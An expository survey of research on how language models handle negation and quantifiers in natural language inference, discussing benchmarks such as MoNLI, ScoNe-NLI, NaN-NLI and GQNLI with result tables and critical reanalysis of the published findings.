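A model can get a negated sentence wrong for several reasons. It may miss the negation, or misjudge which part of the sentence the negation applies to (its scope). It may also get both of these right and still fail to reverse the direction of the inference. Each ability has its own minimal pair, two items that differ in one respect and have different labels:

| Ability | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
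|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the negation | The man owns a dog | The man has a dog | entailment |
| | The man does not own a dog | The man has a dog | contradiction |
| Finding its scope | The guest who ate wasn't ill | The guest ate | entailment |
| | The guest who didn't eat was ill | The guest ate | contradiction |
| Reversing the inference | She bought fruit | She bought apples | neutral |
| | She didn't buy fruit | She didn't buy apples | entailment |

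Both premises about the guest contain exactly one negation, so spotting it doesn't help by itself. In "She didn't buy fruit", the negation is easy to spot and covers the whole sentence, but a model must also know that a negated sentence entails its more specific versions. A model that reads every "not" as a contradiction gets this item wrong.

### Negations that make no difference

Ordinary test sets give little evidence of how well models handle negation. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) used a program to find negated sentences in SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, a collection of the early Recognizing Textual Entailment sets. Negated sentences made up 1.2% of SNLI, 7.2% of RTE and 22.6% of MultiNLI. In general English, the share ranged from 9% on Wikipedia to 30% in written conversations. SNLI has so few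 because its premises are photo captions, and people seldom describe what a photo doesn't show.

The researchers then read 100 pairs with negation from each corpus and checked whether deleting the negation would change the label. It would not in 76% of the RTE pairs, 52% of the MultiNLI pairs and 48% of the SNLI pairs. For example, a premise about a shirtless man performing with a baton entails that a man is doing things with a baton, and it would still do so if he were wearing a shirt. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco later found the same two problems, few negations and many unimportant ones, in eight corpora covering six language tasks (*An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, 2022).

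To make negation matter, Hossain and colleagues took 500 random pairs from each of their three corpora and added "not" to the main verb of both sentences. Combining the old and new sentences gave three new pairs for each original, or 4,500 in all. One SNLI pair turned into these:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are near the computers | entailment (original) |
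| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are near the computers | neutral |
| Two people are working on computers | Two people are not near computers | contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers | Two people are not near computers | neutral |

The researchers labelled every new pair by hand, because no rule can derive the new labels from the old one. "Dr. Pridi was forced into exile, and Field Marshal Pibul again assumed power" entails that Pibul was a field marshal, and it still does when "was forced" is changed to "was not forced". Some labels depend on an everyday reading of the sentences. For example, "Tropical Storm Debby is not blamed for several deaths across the Caribbean" is labelled as entailing "A tropical storm has not caused loss of life", though strictly it doesn't, since another storm could have killed people.

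Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, report how BERT and RoBERTa do on these pairs after fine-tuning on the original corpora:

| Model | Corpus | All ordinary items | Ordinary items with negation | New negated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | SNLI | 89.9% | 89.4% | 44.8% |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI | 84.5% | 84.3% | 63.5% |
| BERT-base | RTE | 64.6% | 53.7% | 52.7% |
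| RoBERTa-large | SNLI | 93.1% | 93.1% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | 90.6% | 90.7% | 69.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | RTE | 83.4% | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Both models scored 20 to 45 points lower on the new pairs. The ordinary negated items in SNLI and MultiNLI had not revealed this weakness with negation, because the models did as well on them as on the rest.

A poor grasp of "not" probably does not explain the whole drop. RoBERTa-large showed no drop on the RTE pairs, which were edited in the same way but have only two labels. With three labels, a model must also distinguish "neutral" from "contradiction", and SNLI has almost no examples with negated captions from which to learn this. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned models on some of the new pairs, but this did not fully solve the problem, as the models still struggled with the pairs from MultiNLI.

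### Swapping nouns under "not"

Adding "not" to a random pair tests several abilities at once. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, isolated the reversal of inference with a set called MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI). They built each item in these steps:

1. Pick a random sentence from the SNLI training data, such as "The three children are not holding plants".
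2. Pick a noun in it and look up more general and more specific nouns in WordNet, a database of word relations. "Flowers" is more specific than "plants".
3. Swap the nouns, provided that the new noun also occurs in SNLI and the new sentence sounds natural.
4. Make two items, one in each direction. Not holding plants entails not holding flowers, while not holding flowers is neutral about plants.

The set has 2,678 items. In 1,202 of them the noun is in the scope of "not", and in the other 1,476 no negation affects it. Half the items are entailments, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because the sentences and nouns come from the models' training data, unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure.

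| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI | MoNLI without negation | MoNLI under "not" | Under "not" after fine-tuning on MoNLI | SNLI after fine-tuning on MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (pre-BERT network) | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

BERT's score of 2.2% is far too low to come from guessing. To be wrong that consistently, a model has to identify which noun is more general and then answer as it would without the "not". The score alone doesn't show whether BERT failed to process the "not" or processed it but failed to reverse the inference.

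BERT's training data contained few examples from which it could learn that negation reverses entailment. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 SNLI pairs with a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results, perhaps because few of those pairs depend on a more general or more specific word. Fine-tuning on some of the "not" items did work, even though those items contained none of the nouns swapped in the test items. BERT also kept its accuracy on SNLI, whereas ESIM's fell by 31 points.

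In every item used for this fine-tuning, the swapped noun is within the scope of a "not", so a model could do well by reversing its answer whenever "not" appears, without working out the scope. Geiger and colleagues also intervened on BERT's internal states to see how it reached its answers, which is a separate kind of evidence.

### Six versions of one sentence

*ScoNe* (Jingyuan She, Potts and colleagues, 2023) closed the loophole by expanding each of the 1,202 negated MoNLI items into a contrast set of six examples, each with up to two negations that may or may not affect the swapped noun. The resulting test is called ScoNe-NLI (Scoped Negation NLI). In the slightly shortened set below, each hypothesis is the premise with "racehorse" instead of "horse".

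| Negations | Premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse | neutral |
| One, not covering the noun | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse | neutral |
| Two, neither covering it | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse | neutral |
| Two, both covering it | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse | neutral |
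| One, covering it | The cowboy did not fall off a horse | entailment |
| Two, one covering it | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important | entailment |

If a cowboy fell off a horse, it doesn't follow that he fell off a racehorse, because the horse may have been a carthorse. But if he did not fall off any horse, he did not fall off a racehorse. Each negation that covers the noun reverses the direction of inference, so the label changes when the number of these negations is odd and stays the same when it is even.

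Several simpler rules get most of the set right. She and colleagues describe the rules in the first two columns below, and the other two follow the same idea:

| Negations | Ignore negation | Reverse if there is exactly one negation | Reverse if there is any negation | Reverse if any negation covers the noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | right | right |
| One, not covering | right | **wrong** | **wrong** | right |
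| Two, neither covering | right | right | **wrong** | right |
| Two, both covering | right | right | **wrong** | **wrong** |
| One, covering | **wrong** | right | right | right |
| Two, one covering | **wrong** | **wrong** | right | right |
| Total | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

MoNLI contains equivalents of the "none" and "one, covering" rows, so it detects only the rule of ignoring negation. All six rows together distinguish the four rules, because each rule fails on a different combination of rows.

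The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa on different mixtures of data. They also prompted InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, in six ways, with and without worked examples. The InstructGPT row gives the best of these results.

| Model and training | None | One, not covering | Two, neither covering | Two, both covering | One, covering | Two, one covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
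| DeBERTa, general NLI data | 82% | 86% | 82% | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| + pairs from Hossain and colleagues | 91% | 89% | 83% | 70% | 37% | 29% |
| + MoNLI | 96% | 88% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| + MoNLI and ScoNe-NLI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InstructGPT, best prompt | 99% | 97% | 98% | 89% | 69% | 43% |

When trained on general data that included MultiNLI and ANLI, DeBERTa behaved almost exactly as if it ignored negation. After training on MoNLI as well, its errors matched the last rule, "reverse if any negation covers the noun". It mostly did not reverse its answer when the negation didn't cover the noun, so it had not used the loophole. But it had not learned that two negations cancel out, which MoNLI did not require. Training on ScoNe-NLI itself removed the remaining errors, again on nouns that the model had not seen swapped in training.

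InstructGPT's best overall score was 82%, compared with 67% for ignoring negation altogether. Nearly all its errors fell in the two rows where ignoring negation gives the wrong answer. The prompt that produced this score included worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Most other prompts produced much lower scores.

The same model did far better when the task looked like ordinary text. She and her colleagues wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories for the model to continue. In one set, a boy called Glen is a fan of learning math, is not a fan, or "isn't just a fan" but obsessive, and his new school then makes him take calculus. The researchers judged 92% of the continuations coherent when the prompt included no examples and 95% when it did.

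They conclude that InstructGPT could reason about negation but struggled to do so in the entailment format. That seems right but incomplete, because the stories are also an easier test. Many continuations would fit a story about a boy who dislikes math, and writing one doesn't require judging whether one sentence strictly follows from another.

### Negating part of a clause

In the tests so far, the negation is nearly always a "not" attached to a verb. *Not another Negation Benchmark* introduced NaN-NLI, a test set that covers negations applying to only part of a clause. For example, "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" means she did feel betrayed. "Not even Ed approved of the plan" means Ed didn't approve, but replacing "even" with "only" makes it mean he did.

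The dataset pairs each of 48 premises, mostly from the negation chapter of a 2002 reference grammar by Geoffrey Pullum and Rodney Huddleston, with about five hypotheses. Each hypothesis differs from its premise as little as possible, often only by a moved or deleted "not". Of the 258 pairs, 45% are contradictions, 38% are entailments and 17% are neutral.

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored lower on NaN-NLI than on two other sets of pairs with negation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with negation, 0.68 on the MultiNLI part of the Hossain pairs and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. It labelled every hypothesis correctly for only 12 of the 48 NaN-NLI premises. Further training on the Hossain pairs raised this to 14.

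The breakdown by construction is more informative, although some of the groups contain only a few items. These are error rates for the model with the extra training:

| Construction | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantifier | Not all, not one, not two | 56% |
| "Not" with a negative adjective or adverb | Not unattractive | 42% |
| "Not" with "even" or "only" | Not even Ed approved of the plan | 26% |
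| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | Not for the first time | 7% |
| "Not" in a coordination | Not on Friday but on Saturday | 0% |

The model handled the last two rows almost perfectly, even though the negation there covers only a phrase, so finding the scope was probably not the main difficulty. It struggled mostly with quantities, which come up in more than half of the pairs. From "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake", for example, it concluded that more than three did.

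A few of the answers scored as errors may be correct. *Not another Negation Benchmark* labels "One year ago this company was ranked in the top ten" as contradicting "Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten". But "not two years ago" normally means less than two years ago, and one year ago fits that. Under the test set's strict definition, the model's answer of "neutral" looks better than the gold label.

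### Larger models and instruction tuning

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested whether much larger models still had these problems. They ran GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and two instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. The prompts for the results below included no worked examples. "Hint" means the prompt mentioned that the question required reasoning about negation.

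| Test set | Guessing | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 | FLAN-T5-XXL (11B), hint | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain pairs, SNLI | 33% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 47.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| Hossain pairs, MultiNLI | 33% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Hossain pairs, RTE | 50% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 29.8% | 46.9% | 37.6% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
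| MoNLI (200 items) | 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |

Size alone made almost no difference among the GPT-Neo and OPT models, and the largest often did worse than smaller ones. This is weak evidence about negation, because most of these models were near chance. Truong and colleagues mention that models of this kind do about as badly on ordinary NLI when given no examples. GPT-J-6B scored 21% on a set with two labels, probably because it failed to use the answer format. Ten worked examples noticeably helped only one mid-sized model on MoNLI.

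A simpler task produced clearer evidence about the effect of model size. The researchers had models complete statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" and measured how often they named a category the subject does belong to, such as "medicine". Larger models made this mistake more often, possibly because they have memorized more facts and so are more likely to produce the familiar word.

Instruction tuning helped InstructGPT on every set except MoNLI. Truong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than model size, but their evidence comes mostly from InstructGPT. FLAN-T5-XXL clearly beat GPT-3 on only two of the five sets, though it is a sixteenth of the size. OpenAI had also not disclosed what InstructGPT's instruction tuning covered, and the researchers note that it may have included similar tasks.

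The MoNLI scores depend heavily on the prompt. She et al. tested the same version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-003, on the same type of item ("one, covering") and got scores from 34% to 69% depending on the prompt's wording, so results from a single prompt can't establish how well this model reverses inferences. Truong et al. add that ChatGPT did well on difficult items in a small trial, so their findings may not hold for later models.

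In these studies, text-davinci-003, from late 2022, is the newest model with a full score on MoNLI, NaN-NLI or ScoNe-NLI. The 2025 and 2026 studies below either use much smaller models or use other tests, and none of them tests a frontier model on the six cowboy sentences.

### Training models on negation

In 2025, Rezaei and Blanco tried to improve how BERT and RoBERTa handle negation before fine-tuning, using two training tasks that need no human labels. For the first, they took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and used grammatical rules to add or remove a negation in the second sentence. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the altered one is "It displayed some images". The model learned to tell which of the two was the real next sentence. The other task was to predict, from the first sentence alone, whether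 the next one would contain a negation.

Choosing the real next sentence was the more useful training task. It raised BERT-base's score from 52.7% to 74.5% on the negated RTE pairs, but only from 44.8% to 47.4% on the SNLI pairs and from 63.5% to 65.0% on the MultiNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large gained 2.5 points on RTE and almost nothing on the other two. The small gains on SNLI and MultiNLI, which use three labels, are consistent with the idea that much of their difficulty may come from the original fine-tuning data, which this training did not change.

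The results were better on CondaQA, a question-answering set in which each passage comes in an original and three edited versions, one of them without the negation. After this training, the share of questions answered correctly for all four versions rose from 2.4% to 17.6% for RoBERTa-base and from 29.6% to 34.0% for RoBERTa-large.

### Finding the negation and its scope directly

Entailment items only indirectly test whether a model can identify a negation's scope, meaning the words it affects. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, asked models to identify the scope directly. They gave GPT-J-6B and the newer Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and no instructions, then a new sentence from a collection of reviews. In one task, the model had to pick out the negation word. In the others, the prompt marked the negation word and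 the model had to report its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The study used a simple heuristic as the baseline.

| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
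| Mark each word 0 or 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

Yanaka and Yamamoto argue that a model with a systematic grasp of scope should do about equally well in every format. But a model that can copy out the scope 76% of the time can evidently identify where the scope ends to some extent, so the 33% for naming the last word must partly reflect difficulty in guessing the task from ten examples. The zeros probably reflect difficulty in writing long strings of digits more than difficulty with negation. The first row is harder to excuse, since the only negation words in the data were "not", "no" and "n't". Both models are small, so the results can't be extended to models many times their size.

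### The same question with and without "not"

Two studies from 2026 include commercial models. Neither uses standard entailment items, but both compare a model's answers to matched questions.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

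| Model | Repeated its answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

By this measure, models still often fail to act on a negation, and the two commercial models do no better than the largest open one. The six open models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident of them, although knowing that the capital is Madrid should make it easier to name somewhere else.

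Models may make some of these errors because they take the "not" for a typing error, as a helpful reader might, since hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately kept questions that nobody would normally ask. A model that assumed a typing error would give the same answer as one that missed the negation.

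Training can change this behaviour, whatever its cause. The researchers noticed that a negation usually shifts the model away from its original answer, but not far enough. Their method amplifies this shift until another answer ranks first, by a larger margin when the model was originally more confident, and trains the model to match the result. They trained Gemma 3 12B on one of their six sources of questions. On the other five, the share of answers that changed rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved a similar share, but largely by teaching the model a few stock replies. In most cases where the stock reply was itself the answer to avoid, the model's answer did not change.

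Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used a task closer to entailment. They gave 29 models a premise like "Savir must be at the party" and asked about a conclusion, such as that Savir will probably be there. They phrased the question in several ways, including "Is it correct that...?", "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" Read literally, the last two should get the same answer. They turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models where this was possible.

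| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same "not" answers, scored the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is well below guessing, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have been following a consistent pattern, most likely ordinary English usage. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" often invites the listener to agree, and Hasan and colleagues themselves call the form ambiguous. The last column gives the scores when the question is read as a request for agreement, calculated as 100% minus the previous column. Scored this way, both Claude models do slightly better than on the "incorrect" questions. It looks as if they took the "not" into account but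 interpreted it differently from the answer key.

This can't be the full explanation. "Is it not probable that...?" also invites agreement, yet the 29 models averaged 56.5% accuracy on it, close to their 58.4% on "Is it false that...?" Gemma 4 31B also does much worse on the "not" questions under either scoring method.

The questions with "false" and "incorrect" are a fairer test because they have only one reading. Average accuracy fell from 71.0% with "true" to 58.4% with "false", and from 69.9% with "correct" to 56.0% with "incorrect". Many of the 29 models are small, and some give the same answer, "yes" or "no", to almost every question. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues took the lower of each model's accuracy on questions where "yes" was right and on those where "no" was right. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure, compared with 10 on the questions without negation,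 so most of the models that failed would have failed without negation too.

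## Quantifiers

On NaN-NLI, the test of negation inside phrases, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model struggled mostly with quantities, as in "not one, not two, but three". The meanings of quantifiers such as "all" and "most" are unusually easy to state exactly, so arithmetic often gives the correct label.

### Quantifiers as relations between sets

Following Andrzej Mostowski's 1957 work, logicians treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. In "Most dogs bark", A is the set of dogs and B is the set of things that bark. The sentence is true if A and B stand in the relation "most". These relations are called generalized quantifiers because they include expressions like "most" and "fewer than five" as well as the "all" and "some" of elementary logic.

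Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, give the conditions in the table below. A ∩ B is the set of things in both A and B (here, the dogs that bark), and A \ B is the set of things in A but not in B (the dogs that don't). Vertical bars around a set mean the number of things in it. The last two columns follow from the conditions.

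| Quantifier | True if | In the example | Position of A ("dogs") | Position of B ("bark") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | A ∩ B is not empty | at least one dog barks | upward | upward |
| all | A is a subset of B | no dog is silent | downward | upward |
| more than k | \|A ∩ B\| > k | the barking dogs number more than k | upward | upward |
| most | \|A ∩ B\| > \|A \ B\| | more dogs bark than don't | non-monotone | upward |
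| few | \|A ∩ B\| < \|A \ B\| | fewer dogs bark than don't | non-monotone | downward |

Replacing "bark" in "Most dogs bark" with the more general "make a noise" may move some dogs from A \ B to A ∩ B, but it cannot move any the other way. If the original sentence is true, the new one is too, so the last column marks this position as upward.

"More than three dogs bark" is true if at least four dogs bark, however many are silent. "Most dogs bark" is true if four bark and three are silent, but false if four bark and five are silent. We therefore need to compare the number of dogs that bark with the number that don't. The same is true of "few", fractions and percentages, which Cui and colleagues call proportional quantifiers.

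In one item from GQNLI, a quantifier test, the premise is "More than five guys chased two girls in the classroom". This entails that no less than four guys did so, because any number above five is also at least four. It is neutral about whether 100% of the guys did, because there may be other guys who didn't.

Another GQNLI premise describes two young men in blue standing over a stove and a third, in red, standing behind them. The hypothesis is "Most men wear blue", and we can find its label by counting:

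1. A is the set of men in the scene, which has three members.
2. B is the set of people wearing blue. Two of the men are in it, so |A ∩ B| = 2.
3. One man is not in it, so |A \ B| = 1.
4. Since 2 > 1, the hypothesis is true and the label is entailment.

By the same count, "At least two men wear red" is a contradiction, because only one man does. Both labels are correct only if the premise mentions every man in the scene.

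Some premises allow a range of numbers. If there are twelve singers and less than half are from Argentina, the number of Argentinians could be anything below six. "Two singers come from Argentina" is true for one of those numbers and false for the others, so the label is neutral.

The definitions do not always match ordinary usage. Under the definition of "few", the sentence "few dogs bark" is true if 49 out of 100 dogs bark, which many English speakers would deny. Some GQNLI labels depend on such readings.

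### Quantifiers in ordinary test sets

Before building their own test, Cui and colleagues measured how often quantifiers appear in existing tests and how they affect accuracy. They sorted quantifiers into 11 categories, six based on counting, four proportional and one for "each other". A program parsed each hypothesis and searched it for patterns typical of each category. About 10% of the hypotheses in SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI contained a quantifier, ranging from 7.5% to 13.2% across the test sets.

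The method is approximate. Cui and colleagues give "Captain Blood has 20/20 vision" as their example of a fraction, but the sentence contains no quantifier over a set of things.

They then fine-tuned large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on a mixture of SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and FEVER-NLI, which was converted from a fact-checking task. The table combines results from six test sets (SNLI, the two halves of MultiNLI and the three rounds of ANLI).

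| Quantifier in the hypothesis | Type | Occurrences | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some, several, many | counting | 517 | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| all, every, each | counting | 611 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| more than k | counting | 85 | 73.0% | 68.2% |
| less than k | counting | 24 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| k (a plain number) | counting | 1,688 | 84.8% | 87.8% |
| between p and k | counting | 10 | 80.0% | 70.0% |
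| a fraction | proportional | 9 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| a percentage | proportional | 18 | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| most | proportional | 78 | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| few | proportional | 46 | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| each other | other | 44 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Any quantifier | | about 3,130 | 83.3% | 85.5% |
| All hypotheses, with or without | | | 84.4% | 87.3% |

Accuracy was lower on hypotheses with a quantifier, by 1.1 points for BERT and 1.8 for RoBERTa. The drop appeared in nearly every test set, although RoBERTa did seven points better than usual on the quantifier items in round 2 of ANLI. The drops are small, though Cui and colleagues call them significant. The comparison can't separate the effect of the quantifier from anything else that makes these sentences harder.

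Cui and colleagues also conclude that proportional quantifiers are harder than counting ones, but there are too few examples to tell whether this is true of fractions and percentages. BERT's 22-point lead over RoBERTa on percentages comes from four items. Cui and colleagues examined all 27 cases with percentages and found that most had the same percentage in the premise and the hypothesis, so these items required little or no inference about quantity.

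The totals also mix easy and difficult test sets. Almost half of the "more than k" hypotheses come from ANLI, which people wrote to fool models. BERT got 35 of the 37 from MultiNLI right, so its overall accuracy of 73% mostly reflects the difficulty of ANLI.

The evidence is better for "most", because 74 of its 78 occurrences are in MultiNLI. On those 74, BERT scored 77% and RoBERTa 82%, compared with about 86% and 89% on MultiNLI as a whole. With so few items, chance could still account for part of the gap.

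Comparing hypotheses by whether their premise also contains a number comes closer to isolating inference about quantity. A model often has to compare numbers when both sentences contain one, but may not have to when only the hypothesis does. On MultiNLI, accuracy on hypotheses with a plain number was 88% when the premise had no quantifier and 81% when the premise also had a number. On SNLI, it was about 92% in both cases. Cui and colleagues write that models "largely fail" when both sentences contain quantifiers, but these scores are too high to support that.

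Proportional quantifiers are rare in all of these data. They account for about one in twenty of the quantifiers found, or roughly 0.5% of all hypotheses, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only about half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Other languages

Languages express quantity differently. English "most" is a determiner, while French and Spanish use nouns that mean "the majority". Earlier research cited by Cui and colleagues also found that speakers of English, French, Slovenian and German differ on the numbers they associate with words like "some". Models might therefore handle quantifiers less accurately in some languages than in others.

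To check this, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM, on English MultiNLI. They tested them on XNLI, a hand-translated version of the MultiNLI test data, in English and five other languages. Over the six languages, mBERT scored 0.9 points higher on hypotheses with quantifiers than on the full set, and XLM scored 0.7 points higher. Accuracy was higher with quantifiers in German and Arabic and lower in Chinese.

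The published figure of 88.9% for mBERT's initial accuracy in Chinese is almost certainly a misprint for about 69%. It is higher than mBERT's score in English, and the published average for the six languages is only possible with the lower figure. Accuracy in Chinese therefore fell by about two points, to 67.1%, rather than by 22.

"Most" and "few" had some of the lowest scores here too, but XNLI has only nine hypotheses with "most" and eleven with "few", translated into each language.

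### GQNLI

Since ordinary test sets contain so few difficult quantifiers, Cui and colleagues wrote a test that consists of nothing else. The adversary model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They built GQNLI in these steps:

1. Sample premises with quantifiers from the SNLI and ANLI test sets and choose ten that suit simple hypotheses about quantity. Add further quantifiers where useful.
2. Write hypotheses and keep those that RoBERTa labels wrongly or is unsure about. Avoid unusual vocabulary so that quantity is the main difficulty.
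3. Have two of the researchers label the resulting 100 pairs.
4. Replace words other than quantifiers, such as "dogs" with "cats", to make more versions with the same labels.

The finished set has 30 premises and 300 hypotheses, with the three labels about equally common. Each sentence in the original pairs contains one to three quantifiers. The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.895 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for ANLI. Unclear labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' errors, although the annotators belonged to the team that wrote the items.

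Cui and colleagues tested seven types of model in 11 versions. "Four sets" in the table means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | All items | Items with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (the adversary) | MultiNLI | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| BERT | four sets | 30.0% | 39.2% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | MultiNLI | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| ELECTRA | four sets | 38.0% | 43.1% |
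| SBERT | four sets | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| RoBERTa | four sets | 39.3% | 58.8% |
| BART | MultiNLI | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| ALBERT | four sets | 41.7% | 49.0% |
| BART | four sets | 42.7% | 52.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI, LingNLI, DocNLI | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI, ANLI | 48.0% | 66.7% |

The adversary scored lowest, at 28.2%, as expected from how the items were chosen. We can learn almost nothing from this score about how well it handles quantifiers in general. It scored above zero because the researchers also kept items on which it was merely unsure, and perhaps because it answered some of the reworded versions correctly.

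The other scores are more informative. Cui and colleagues argue that nothing in the construction stopped models with a different architecture and training data from doing well, yet none did. Their point is fair, and it suggests that other models of that generation shared many of RoBERTa's errors. But the models were not very different from one another. Most had trained on the same NLI data, in which difficult quantifiers are rare, and SBERT was built on RoBERTa.

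More training data raised RoBERTa's score by 11 points and DeBERTa-v3's by 13, but BART's by only 1.4. The 300 items are variations on 100 problems, so the sampling error on each score could be as much as five points, and small differences between models mean little. The best score, 48%, is still clearly above chance. The other DeBERTa-v3 version scored 45%, which is hard to compare with the other scores because DocNLI merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label.

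Some answers changed when only the colours in an item changed. In one item, two thirds of six children wear red tops and one third wear green. The hypothesis is that between 80% and 90% of the children do not wear red. The true figure is 33%, so the correct label is contradiction. The DeBERTa-v3 version trained on DocNLI labelled this item correctly, but not after the researchers changed red to beige and green to cyan. The arithmetic is the same with either pair of colours, so the model can't have relied on it alone.

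Cui and colleagues repeat their conclusion that counting quantifiers are generally easier than proportional ones, but their figures for GQNLI give it little support. Nine of the 11 model versions scored higher on items with the proportional quantifier "most" than overall, and the best model got 67% of these items right, compared with 45% of those with a plain number. "Some" was comparatively easy, and "between" and "less than k" were usually hard. However, "most" occurs only 18 times in GQNLI and "few" only nine. Many items also contain several quantifiers, so a different word may have caused an error in the "most" category.

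### Does negation make quantifiers harder?

In the appendix to Cui and colleagues' paper, 10 of the 11 model versions scored higher on the items with negation than on GQNLI as a whole. The exception was BART trained on MultiNLI, which scored 35% on the negation items and 41% overall. The best model scored 67% on the negation items and 48% overall. The negation results conflict with part of the introduction's claim that generalized quantifiers are particularly difficult for language models when combined with negation or subsumption.

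The evidence for extra difficulty is that some models got 0% in some categories. BERT, for example, got every negated item with "some" wrong. Cui and colleagues take such results to mean that models predicted the opposite label. But the categories are tiny. The negated items contain 81 quantifiers, of which only nine are "some" and three are "between". Of the 121 scores in the appendix (11 model versions in 11 categories), 25 are 0% and 17 are 100%. Extreme scores in both directions are normal with so few items. A model that guesses has about a 30% chance of getting three separate items all wrong, and the chance is higher if the three are versions of one problem, because the model will often repeat its answer.

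The higher overall scores don't prove that negation makes quantifiers easier either. All 11 percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 51, so there were apparently 51 negated items. If each problem appears in three versions, as the size of the set suggests, there are only about 17 different problems. A score from 17 problems has a sampling error of about 12 points, and the best model's gain of 19 points is not much larger. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same items and most would have benefited if a few problems were easy.

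A fair test would pair each negated item with one that differs only in the negation, as ScoNe-NLI's contrast sets do. GQNLI's negated items are not paired this way, so they may also differ from the rest in their labels, the number of quantifiers, or the amount of arithmetic they require.

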